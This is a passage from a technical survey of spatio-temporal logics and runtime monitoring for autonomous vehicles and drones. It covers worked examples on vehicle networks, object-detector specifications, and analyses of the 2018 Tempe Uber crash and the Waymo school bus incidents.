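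Other spatial operators are abbreviations. "Somewhere within d" is true R[0,d] φ, and "everywhere within d" is ¬(somewhere within d ¬φ). SSTL's "surrounded" combines reach and escape. It holds at a location if the location satisfies φ, no route of length up to d leads from it through φ-locations to one where neither φ nor ψ holds, and no route through φ-locations alone leads a distance d or more away.

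Nenzi and colleagues define robustness with maxima and minima, as in STL. For φ R[d1,d2] ψ at a location, the value of a route is the smaller of the robustness of ψ at its end and the lowest robustness of φ before the end. The robustness of the formula is the maximum value over all routes of permitted length. For escape, the value of a route is the lowest robustness of φ anywhere on it.

The graph is a function of time. In the running example of Nenzi and colleagues, a network of mobile sensors, an edge connects two devices whenever they are within radio range, so edges appear and disappear as the devices move. Weights can also represent quantities other than distance. In a simulated epidemic, the nodes are people and the weight of an edge is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of infection between the two, so adding weights along a route corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

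Each reach or escape operator uses only the graph at one moment. If A can contact B now and B can contact C a second later, B can carry a message from A to C, but neither moment's graph contains a route from A to C. The engineer has to express such a relay by nesting operators, as in "within one hop there is a vehicle that will eventually be within one hop of C".

### Four vehicles in a line

Take four vehicles A, B, C and D that drive in a line, each with a radio link only to the vehicle directly ahead and the one directly behind. Each reports the current range of its long-range sensor, and a sensor counts as working if its range exceeds 150 metres. The requirement is that from every vehicle, one with a working long-range sensor can be reached within two communication hops. At a single vehicle, the formula is

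true R[0,2] (range > 150), with lengths in hops.

Only B's sensor works. The table shows the result with all three links and after the link between B and C drops:

| Vehicle | Range (m) | Margin over 150 m | Within two hops, all links | Robustness | Within two hops, no link B–C | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −90 | A, B, C | 40 | A, B | 40 |
| B | 190 | 40 | A, B, C, D | 40 | A, B | 40 |
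| C | 90 | −60 | A, B, C, D | 40 | C, D | −30 |
| D | 120 | −30 | B, C, D | 40 | C, D | −30 |

With all links in place, A and C reach B in one hop, D reaches B in two hops through C, and B needs none, so the formula holds at every vehicle. After the link between B and C drops, A and B are unaffected, but C and D can reach only each other. The better of their two sensors falls 30 metres short, so the formula fails at both.

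The monitor finds these values by flooding, without listing every route. In the first round, each vehicle receives its neighbours' margins. In the second, it receives the largest margin that each neighbour received in the first. B's margin of 40 reaches A and C in round one and D in round two. The running time of the complete offline algorithm grows linearly with the size of the formula, the length of the recording and the number of edges, and quadratically with the number of locations.

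The robustness of 40 means that the verdict holds under any loss of sensor range below 40 metres. It does not reflect the dependence of C and D on a single link, because the distance limits in reach and escape are either met or not, with no margin of their own. Robustness at D therefore stays at 40 while the radio link between B and C weakens, and drops to −30 when the link fails.

STREL evaluates formulas locally, so Nenzi and colleagues note that a property of the whole network, such as one that must hold "from every vehicle", requires a conjunction over all locations. Evaluating "everywhere within three hops, a working sensor is within two hops" at vehicle A alone covers all four vehicles only while all links are in place. After the drop, "everywhere" at A covers only A and B, where a working sensor is still within two hops, so the monitor would report that the requirement is satisfied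 even though half the fleet has lost contact. As an alternative, Nenzi and colleagues suggest evaluating "everywhere" on a second graph that links devices by proximity instead of radio contact and always connects all of them.

Temporal operators can then allow for short interruptions. For example, the requirement "whenever no working sensor is within two hops, one must be within two hops again in at most 2 seconds" holds at C and D if the dropped link returns after 1.5 seconds.

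### Monitoring with alternating automata

The algorithm by Nenzi and colleagues needs the complete recording because it evaluates the inner parts of a formula first. An online monitor cannot always evaluate them first, because they may depend on future data. For example, consider the property "within two hops there is a vehicle whose sensor will be working within a second". When the current graph arrives, the monitor cannot yet determine which vehicle that will be, so it has to store several possibilities, such as "B's sensor will be working within a second, or C's will".

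*Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (Balakrishnan, Paul and colleagues, 2025) uses an alternating automaton to check a formula over a changing graph of locations. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton can move to any of several states and accepts if at least one of them leads to acceptance. An alternating automaton can also require several states to all lead to acceptance, so the monitor tracks an and/or combination of states. Each state represents one part of the formula at one location. At every time step, the monitor reads the new graph and replaces each state in the combination with what still has to be checked. A weighted version of the automaton computes robustness.

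For a formula with |φ| parts and |L| locations, the automaton has at most 2|L||φ| states. The construction first turns time limits into chains of single steps, so at one sample every 10 milliseconds a limit of one second adds about 100 steps to the formula. In the worst case, monitoring a trace of length *n* with |Q| states takes time proportional to

*n* · |Q| · 2^|Q| · *b*^*k*,

where *b* is the largest number of links at any location and *k* is the number of hops at which every route exceeds the distance limit. The factor 2^|Q| bounds the size of the and/or combination. Even a formula with three parts over four vehicles allows 24 states and about 17 million terms.

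Actual combinations are usually far smaller. Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated drone swarms with ground stations and measured the average time per step on a laptop, with one drone as the starting location. The first property requires a drone that loses contact with the swarm to regain contact or reach a ground station within a second. The second requires a drone to avoid obstacles and stay within two hops of a ground station until it reaches its goal.

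| Drones | Ground stations | Regain contact (ms per step) | Avoid obstacles and stay in contact (ms per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.106 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.131 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.121 | 0.295 |

The slowest case, repeated for all 15 drones, takes about 4.4 milliseconds per step, less than half the sampling period. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their method handles many agents without significant slowdown. This is plausible for the first property, but the second took almost three times as long with 15 drones as in the slower test with 10, and they did not test a larger swarm.

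### Without a shared clock

The drone monitor assumes that all measurements carry time stamps from one central clock. In a real fleet, each vehicle has its own clock, and synchronisation only keeps each clock within some bound ε of the true time. Two measurements whose time stamps differ by up to 2ε may therefore be simultaneous. Suppose ε is 0.05 seconds, A's sensor fails from 10.00 to 10.04 seconds on A's clock, and C's fails from 10.08 to 10.12 seconds on C's clock. The failures may have overlapped even though the recorded intervals do not.

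Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, let the engineer write ordinary STL as if there were one clock. Their monitor finds every moment at which some permitted alignment of the clocks makes the formula true. If the formula describes a violation, here "both sensors are down", the monitor returns every moment at which the violation could have happened.

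They handle only the part of STL in which at least one side of every "and" contains no temporal operators. This restriction avoids keeping track of all alignments of the clocks. Without it, one alignment could satisfy the first half of an "and" and a different alignment the second half, and there may be none that satisfies both. Each predicate compares a single agent's signal with a constant, so the logic cannot express a minimum distance between two vehicles that each report their own position. It also has no graph or spatial operators.

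The exact algorithm takes time exponential in the number of agents, so Koll and Abbas implemented a faster version that may report too many moments but never misses one. They tested it on random 6-second signals with an ε of 0.05 seconds. It finished within 6 seconds for up to 57 agents when the formula only required all signals to be positive at once. With two formulas that nest temporal operators, it did so for only up to 9 agents on one and 6 on the other. They call this real-time monitoring, although the program works on finished recordings. They also assume that agents do not fail, so the method does not cover a vehicle that drops out.

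### Known locations and trustworthy signals

All these methods assume that the monitor knows the locations and that the signals at each location are correct. Balakrishnan and colleagues list the fixed set of locations as a limitation and suggest adding locations during the run as future work. The assumption is reasonable for a fleet, because each vehicle has an identifier, measures its own position and battery level, and reports them. If a vehicle stops reporting, the monitor can identify which one.

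Sensors in a network also give wrong readings, but comparing neighbouring sensors can help to detect these errors, because separate instruments measure related quantities. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention power grids, where operators can check whether a sudden spike at one point is real by looking for the same spike at neighbouring points. A spatial logic can express this check in one line.

With a single camera, there is no second source to check detections against. If each detected object becomes a node in a graph, a pedestrian the detector misses is missing from the graph too. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that predict future violations of STREL formulas, and cites earlier work on STREL monitoring with imprecise signals. Error bounds of this kind help when a position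 is badly estimated, but not when a pedestrian goes undetected, because there is no position estimate to bound.

Treating every pixel as a location would restore the fixed list of locations, but a 1280 by 720 image has about 920,000 pixels, and because they stay in place, a formula could follow the brightness at one pixel but not a pedestrian walking across the image. Objects in an image also have width and height and can overlap, whereas a node in a graph has no extent. Hekmatnejad and colleagues similarly consider SSTL and SpaTeL useful mainly for recognising patterns and not designed for physical objects in two or three dimensions. Their own logic works with the regions that detected objects occupy.

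## Why learned perception and control are hard to specify, 2016 to 2026

Before a formula can refer to the region a pedestrian occupies, a program has to identify which parts of the image show a pedestrian. Engineers normally check a program against a written requirement. A sorting program, for example, must output the same items it was given, in ascending order. No comparable requirement exists for a pedestrian detector. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write one for any task that mimics human perception. Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry had already argued this in 2016.

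### No formula for "pedestrian"

The usual specification of a program that computes an output y from an input x has the form

∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

where the precondition P describes the inputs the program must handle and the postcondition Q describes a correct output. For a detector, x is an image. A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels consists of about 2.8 million numbers, and Q would have to be true exactly when the boxes in y enclose the pedestrians in x. Nobody knows how to write Q in terms of those numbers. Moving the whole image one pixel to the left changes most of them without affecting the pedestrian, while painting over a small group of pixels can remove a distant pedestrian entirely.

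Developers use labelled images instead of a definition. Training adjusts the network's weights w to minimise

(1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

where the m images xᵢ have labels yᵢ, ℓ measures the error on one image, and R(w) penalises complicated networks. This sets a target for the average error over the examples. It does not demand a correct answer on any single image, and images outside the set do not enter into it at all. The labels also inherit whatever the annotators left undecided, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

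A simulator does supply a definition, because it generates each image from a description s of the scene, with every object and its position. "For every scene s, the network lists exactly the pedestrians in s" is then a complete formal requirement. Seshia and colleagues use such scenes to define a weaker property, semantic robustness:

∀s, s′. s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(render(s)) ≈ f(render(s′))

One requirement for a perception network is that it give similar outputs for images of similar scenes. A network can satisfy this requirement on simulated images and still fail on images from a real camera. A monitor on the road cannot evaluate the requirement because it has no description of the true scene.

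The precondition P is as hard to specify as Q. Guarantees for learned models usually assume that inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the training data, and nobody can write down the distribution of street scenes. In practice, developers set operating limits. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists those that Uber set for its self-driving test cars around Tempe, Arizona, in 2018: mapped routes, no highways, no more than 45 mph (72 km/h), and no heavy rain or snow. None of these limits concerns who might be on the road or what they might be doing.

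Q also cannot require a correct output every time, because no detector achieves that. Missing a pedestrian for one frame is usually harmless at 80 metres but may be fatal at 15. Most of the errors Kaul and colleagues measured were not critical. The tolerance for errors therefore has to depend on the car's speed, the distance and the planner's next decision, none of which a detector computes.

Researchers have also written properties that don't require a definition of a pedestrian. The best known is robustness to small changes of the input (unrelated to the robustness of an STL formula), which requires that two nearly identical images get nearly identical outputs. A detector that never reports anything satisfies this property. The property is also hard to monitor, because it compares pairs of inputs and a run supplies only one image at a time. A monitor would have to alter each image and run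 the network again to check even a few of the pairs.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was walking across a street in Tempe, pushing a bicycle. The car had not overlooked her. According to the NTSB, its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her from then on, but it never classified her as a pedestrian:

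| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
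| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Lidar is a laser scanner, and "other" was the class for unknown objects. Each time the software changed the pedestrian's class, it stopped using her earlier positions. Without them, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left-hand lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the drive, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

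The relabelled cyclist in the KITTI frames violated a requirement that needs no labels. A variant that also needs none is "every object gets a class within 1 second and then keeps it". This variant leaves open whether the radar and lidar detections belong to the same object and whether "other" counts as a class, and the answers determine when the Tempe recording first violates it.

| Identity of the object | Does "other" count as a class? | First violation, seconds before impact |
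|---|---|---|
| Radar and lidar detections are one object | Yes or no | 5.2 |
| The lidar detection starts a new object | Yes | 4.2 |
| The lidar detection starts a new object | No | 3.8 |
| Every change of class starts a new object | Yes | Never |

If "other" is not a class and the lidar object is new, the object is classified as a vehicle after exactly the permitted second and loses that class when the alternation begins. Uber's software did treat the lidar detection as a new object, so the realistic answers are 4.2 and 3.8 seconds. In the last row, the property holds throughout because the tracker assigns a new identity at each change, so no object ever changes class.

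All three violations came early enough for the car to stop. It was travelling at about 20 m/s and was about 72 metres away 3.8 seconds before the impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

However, the alarm would have indicated only that an object had changed class. The software had not yet predicted that the object would enter the car's path, and braking hard for every such change in the next lane could endanger the traffic behind. The alarm's usefulness would have depended on how often it sounded on uneventful drives. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, so even a rare false alarm would have recurred.

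A milder response would have been to sound an alarm for the human operator. She was looking down, towards her phone, from 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. Some 19 minutes earlier, when the system had announced that it was disengaging, she had taken control within 3 seconds. Suppose she had again taken 3 seconds to respond, then braked as hard as the road allowed, at about 9 m/s². An alarm 5.2 seconds before the impact would have left her about 40 metres to stop in, and she would have needed 22. An alarm at 4.2 seconds would have left roughly the distance she needed. With an alarm at 3.8 seconds, the car would have reached the crossing point at 30 to 40 km/h instead of 63. Whether the alarm came in time could therefore have depended on how the property was worded.

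Even late braking might have prevented the collision. Volvo, which built the car, had equipped it with an emergency brake, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's simulations showed that, with ideal sensors, the brake would have engaged 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to get past.

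The property also misses the defect, the loss of the tracking history. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history when an object's class changes. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). A more specific property would be "no object that has moved more than a metre in the past second has a stationary predicted path". The recording probably violates it at 4.2 seconds, when the lidar had been following a walking woman for a second. But an engineer would most likely think of this property after investigating the crash.

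If the software had classified her as a vehicle from start to finish, the original property would have held, even though every predicted path would probably have been wrong. Consistency properties can expose changes in a detector's classifications, but not a mistake it repeats in every frame. Logics for detected objects make such properties precise, including what counts as the same object.

### Learned controllers

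A learned controller can be much easier to specify than a learned detector, even when both are equally opaque. For example, a neural network might receive the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, and output a deceleration. Its inputs have physical units, so an engineer can write an ordinary precondition and postcondition, such as "if the gap is below 10 metres and the closing speed above 5 m/s, the deceleration is at least 3 m/s²".

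Often this is unnecessary, because the engineer can judge the controller by its effect on the car. "The gap always exceeds 5 metres" is an STL property of the closed loop, in which the controller acts on the car and the car's movement changes the controller's next inputs. Engineers can apply this property and compute its robustness whether the controller is a neural network or written by hand. Developers who train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, have traditionally used a numerical reward as the specification. When the reward is added up over a drive, many smooth kilometres can outweigh one collision, but a collision violates the "always" property however well the rest of the drive goes.

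Measured inputs also contain errors, but an engineer can compare a speed sensor with a reference instrument over its whole range, while nobody can test a camera on every possible street.

The advantage disappears if the controller reads images directly, as in Nvidia's experimental self-driving system, where a network maps camera images to steering. The precondition "the gap is below 10 metres" becomes "the image shows a vehicle less than 10 metres away", which again needs the missing definition. The closed-loop property is still easy to write, but the controller may not output a gap or list of objects for a monitor to read.

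The monitor then needs its own detector. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such extra modules can be brittle and badly calibrated, and in 2026 they still describe specifications over learned representations as an open challenge. New concepts can also require new modules. For example, a classifier that recognises when a robot's gripper is holding an object may not help with a property about dropping it. Kapoor and colleagues instead define predicates by comparing the current image with reference images.

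### Requirements for the whole car

For perception, Seshia and colleagues recommend starting with the system as a whole. Their example is an emergency brake that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles, with the STL requirement

G (car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ)

This formula does not include pixels or classes. In a simulator, the distance is exact, so a program can search for scenes in which the requirement fails, a process called falsification. In 2017, Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Seshia published a compositional version that analyses the network and the rest of the car separately.

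Separating them helps because many detection errors cannot affect the outcome. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car hits it even with a perfect detector. If the obstacle is well away from the road, the car avoids it even if the detector never detects it. Misclassified images matter only in the remaining scenes, where a perfect detector would prevent a collision that would happen without detection. A program can identify those scenes using a simple stand-in for the network, then test the real network only on images of them.

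This shows the developers where to look for dangerous errors but does not define what the network must do. Seshia and colleagues say the constraints they derive on the network's inputs are guidance for finding counterexamples, not a specification of the network. The search can also fail to find a counterexample that exists.

A violation of the system requirement does not show which component failed, if any did. In January 2026, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before contact. If that account is right, the car violated any reasonable minimum-distance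 requirement even though its detector worked. Its speed near a school remains in question, and the US regulator is investigating it.

Carmakers also buy detectors from suppliers, who cannot guarantee anything about brakes and planners they have never seen, so the requirement has to cover the detector alone. The CPS-VO abstract *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, for a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes the form such guarantees should take as "still unclear". The project's logic was meant to become the basis of a requirements language between suppliers and carmakers.

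### Bounds on the detector's error

Such a requirement can take the form of a perception contract, which limits how far the detector's estimate may differ from the true value. The limit can depend on the situation. The engineer then has to show separately that the car is safe whenever the contract holds and that the detector meets the contract.

Suppose the same car approaches a stopped vehicle and must stop at least 5 metres behind it. Its planner starts braking when the estimated gap falls to 36 metres. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop, so braking must begin while the true gap is at least 5 + v²/16. The car is therefore safe as long as

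estimated gap − true gap ≤ 31 − v²/16.

The contract allows the detector to overestimate the gap by up to 6 metres at 20 m/s and by almost 25 metres at 10 m/s. With an overestimate of 10 metres, the faster car would stop only 1 metre behind the vehicle, while the slower one would have nearly 20 metres to spare. The contract thus reflects that the danger of a given error depends on the situation. This requirement needs no limit on underestimates, but another would have to prevent the needless braking they can cause.

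A monitor can check the contract offline on labelled recordings, but not on the road, where the true gap is unavailable. The formula also does not cover vehicles that the detector misses, so the contract needs a second clause for them.

An engineer can calculate that clause from the same requirement. At 20 m/s and 30 images a second, the car moves 0.67 metres between images. The first image inside 36 metres may be taken at little more than 35.3 metres, and braking must begin by 30 metres. If the estimates are otherwise exact and the planner keeps braking once it has started, the detector can miss the vehicle in eight consecutive images, starting with that one, but a ninth miss may be too many.

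Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues derive assumptions of this kind automatically from a system requirement. In outline, they remove the network from a model of the system, allow any sequence of outputs in its place, and compute which sequences keep the system safe. The assumption is that the network produces only those sequences. Its validity depends on the models of the planner, the brakes and the surroundings. If the wet road in the model offers more grip than the real one, eight misses may already be too many.

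A monitor can check a derived assumption only if it has access to the quantities in it. "The detector does not miss a real vehicle nine times in a row" depends on whether a vehicle is really there, so only an offline monitor with labels can check it. A monitor on the road could check an assumption about the detector's outputs alone, but nine consecutive frames without a detection can mean either an empty road or a missed vehicle. If the assumption permits such a sequence, the car may hit a missed vehicle, and if it forbids the sequence, the monitor raises an alarm on every empty road. Another sensor would be needed to distinguish the two cases.

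These approaches cover different parts of the problem:

| Approach | Can a monitor check it on the road? | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for the whole car | Only with estimated distances | What the detector itself must do |
| Consistency of the object stream | Yes | Errors that stay the same from frame to frame |
| Perception contract | No, because it needs the true values | Which images the detector must handle |
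| Assumption derived from a system requirement | Only if it mentions outputs alone | Anything missing from the model of the car and its surroundings |

### Stopped school buses

Traffic law supplies some system requirements ready-made. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and remain stopped. These signals include flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side of the bus. A simplified version of the rule is

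G (stop arm out ⇒ ¬ passing the bus).

An STL monitor could easily check this formula, but its two predicates are hard to specify, as a series of official inquiries into Waymo's cars illustrates.

"Passing the bus" can be hard to define by position alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its first inquiry in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the bus's entire left side. A predicate that compared only positions along the bus's lane might not have become true until the car had driven past the children.

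In its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on because the software had concluded that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software already had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, and when this conflicted with the duty to remain stationary, it wrongly gave the obstruction rule precedence. The remedy was to prevent it from doing so. Waymo did not give perception as the cause, although the software has to rely on perception to determine that a bus's stop arm is out.

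A monitor could have detected this fault from the car's own signals, without labels or a second detector. If the software still registered that the stop arm was out when the car moved off, the car violated the formula at that moment. Waymo found the first known case on 22 September 2025 through what it calls field monitoring, and installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. In the meantime, its cars received 12 citations for the same behaviour. A check during the drive that triggered a response could have kept the cars stationary.

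A different kind of incident occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after the fix. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

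If a monitor had taken the value of "stop arm out" from that answer, the predicate would have been false and the formula true, so the monitor would have reported no violation. Until the answer arrived, the open question showed that the value was unknown. A monitor with a verdict for unknown predicates could have used this, for example by requiring the car to wait until its own cameras and the assistant agreed. Once the answer replaced "unknown" with "false", the monitor would have had no indication of an error. The evidence of the violation came from cameras mounted on the bus.

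The term "active signals" is also less well defined than the law makes it sound. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin school district met in December 2025 to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that developers have to collect examples of what a signal looks like even when it is designed to be conspicuous.

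According to Blad, the Austin district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine by late January 2026, and the violations in Austin had continued after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has yet to determine the causes of the later incidents. If the software had correctly registered that the stop arm was out, a monitor inside the car could have detected the violations. If the software had the wrong information, as on 12 January, the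 monitor would have needed another source of information.

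## Logics that speak about detected objects, 2018 to 2024

The school bus rule needs only two predicates because it concerns one bus. Most detector requirements concern every object in view, which does not fit STL's fixed list of signals. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Southern California and Toyota developed three logics for such requirements, each extending the one before.

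### The object stream

An object stream D is a finite sequence of frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write D(i) for the set of objects in frame i and τ(i) for the time the camera took it. A lookup function takes a frame and an object's identifier and returns the object's attributes, which can include its laser-scan points.

The stream can hold a detector's output, human labels or both. If it holds both, a formula can specify how far and how often the detector's output may deviate from the labels. If it holds only the detector's output, a formula can only check whether that output is consistent with itself and with what the engineer knows about how objects move.

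Hekmatnejad and colleagues use six KITTI frames, 0.04 seconds apart, as their running example. They took the classes, confidences and boxes from SqueezeDet, a neural object detector, and assigned the identifiers by hand. A dash means the frame contains no object with that identifier.

| Frame | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car 0.88 | Cyclist 0.75 | Pedestrian 0.63 | Pedestrian 0.64 | – |
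| 1 | Car 0.88 | Cyclist 0.57 | Pedestrian 0.64 | – | – |
| 2 | Car 0.89 | Pedestrian 0.65 | Pedestrian 0.64 | – | – |
| 3 | Car 0.92 | Cyclist 0.59 | Pedestrian 0.72 | Car 0.58 | Pedestrian 0.76 |
| 4 | Car 0.91 | Pedestrian 0.80 | – | – | – |
| 5 | Car 0.92 | Cyclist 0.62 | Pedestrian 0.68 | – | – |

### Stored times and quantified objects

*Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), the first of the three. TQTL builds on Timed Propositional Temporal Logic (Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger, 1994), whose distinctive feature is the freeze operator. The formula x.φ stores the current frame in the variable x and then evaluates φ. Inside φ, "time − x" is the number of seconds since that frame, and "frame − x" is the number of frames since it.

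An STL time limit is a special case. F[a,b] φ means the same as

x. F (a ≤ time − x ≤ b ∧ φ).

The freeze operator can also express a time limit that spans several events. For example, "the brake comes on and then the car stops, all within 6 seconds" can be written as x. F (brake on ∧ F (car stopped ∧ time − x ≤ 6)), where x stores the starting time. In STL, each limit counts from when its own operator starts, so the obvious formula would have to divide the 6 seconds between the two steps in advance.

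TQTL also adds two quantifiers over objects. The formula ∀id.φ requires φ to hold for every object in the current frame, and ∃id.φ requires it to hold for at least one.

A 2021 project poster on CPS-VO combines both features in one requirement. If an object is a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, then for the next five frames it must still be a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6:

G (x. ∀id@x. (C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → G (y. x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6)))

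Here C(x, id) is the class of object id in frame x, and P(x, id) is its confidence. In the six KITTI frames, only object 2 in frame 0 meets the condition, with a confidence of 0.75. The formula fails one frame later, before any change of class, because the confidence drops to 0.57. Of the five frames after frame 0, only frame 5 meets the requirement.

The poster also describes, in words, a relaxed version that accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the detector found the cyclist. Frames 2, 3 and 4 now pass, because they contain pedestrians whose box centres are 37, 18 and 23 pixels from the centre of the cyclist's box in frame 0. Frame 1 still fails, because its nearest pedestrian is about 340 pixels away. The added condition depends on position instead of identity, so it works even if the tracker has given the object a new identifier. But it also accepts a wrong class, which may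 be good enough for deciding to brake, though the Tempe crash showed that it is not good enough for predicting a path.

In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues proposed TQTL as an additional, label-free measure of a detector's quality. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) suggests the cyclist requirement as one of the tests its method uses to infer which part of a perception system has failed.

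### Boxes as regions

TQTL formulas can use the coordinates of a bounding box, but the logic has no operators for the region inside it. An engineer therefore cannot directly require that an object's box overlap its box in an earlier frame.

Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), from Mohammad Hekmatnejad's 2021 doctoral thesis, adds spatial operators. As *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) defines the logic, a formula can combine bounding boxes by union and complement, test whether the result is empty, and compare areas. It can also compare distances between reference points, such as the centres or left edges of two boxes.

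Hekmatnejad and colleagues released Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) in 2022 and published the journal version in 2024. STPL combines TQTL with S4u, a logic of regions and their boundaries. S4u extends S4, an older modal logic whose "necessarily" can also mean "interior", with a universal operator (the u) for statements about the whole space. David Gabelaia and colleagues had already combined S4u with LTL in 2005, but they studied which formulas a computer can decide rather than how to monitor a recording.

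STPL has two kinds of expression. A spatial term T denotes a region, and a formula φ is true or false. In slightly simplified notation, the grammar of spatial terms is

T ::= σ(id) | ∁T | T ⊓ T | I T | Xˢ T | T Uˢ T

and the main rules for formulas are

φ ::= x.φ | ∃id.φ | ∃id@x.φ | id = id | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | Y φ | φ U φ | φ S φ | time − x ∼ t | frame − x ∼ n | C(id) = c | P(id) ∼ a | Area(T) ∼ r | ∃ₛ T

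where ∼ is any comparison, such as < or ≥. X and Y refer to the next and the previous frame. The spatial symbols have the following meanings:

- σ(id) is the region that the object occupies, usually its bounding box.
- ∁T, the complement, is everything outside T.
- T₁ ⊓ T₂, the intersection, is the region that T₁ and T₂ share.
- I T, the interior, is T without its boundary.
- Xˢ T is the region that T denotes in the next frame.
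- ∃ₛ T, "spatially exists", is true if T contains at least one point.

The interior distinguishes boxes that overlap from boxes that only touch. If two boxes share only an edge, their intersection is a line, so ∃ₛ (T₁ ⊓ T₂) is true, but ∃ₛ I(T₁ ⊓ T₂) is false. Union, written ⊔, follows from complement and intersection, just as "or" follows from "not" and "and".

The spatial versions of the temporal operators are defined like the ordinary ones, with union in place of "or" and intersection in place of "and". Spatial "eventually", Fˢ T, is the union of the regions that T denotes from now on, and spatial "always", Gˢ T, is their intersection. Spatial "until", T₁ Uˢ T₂, contains every point that T₁ covers in each frame until T₂ covers it. All of them can have time limits.

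Take two objects p and q, each 3 units high and at the same height in the image, that move horizontally past each other:

| Frame | p covers | q covers | Added to p Uˢ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 5 to 9 | 0 to 2 | Nothing |

Over all four frames, Fˢ p extends from 0 to 9 and has an area of 27. Over the first three frames, Gˢ p extends from 3 to 4 and has an area of 3. Over all four frames, Gˢ p is empty, because by the fourth frame p has left every point it covered at the start. The formula ∃ₛ Gˢ p ("some point stays covered throughout") is therefore false for the four frames, whereas G ∃ₛ p ("in every frame, some point is covered") is true.

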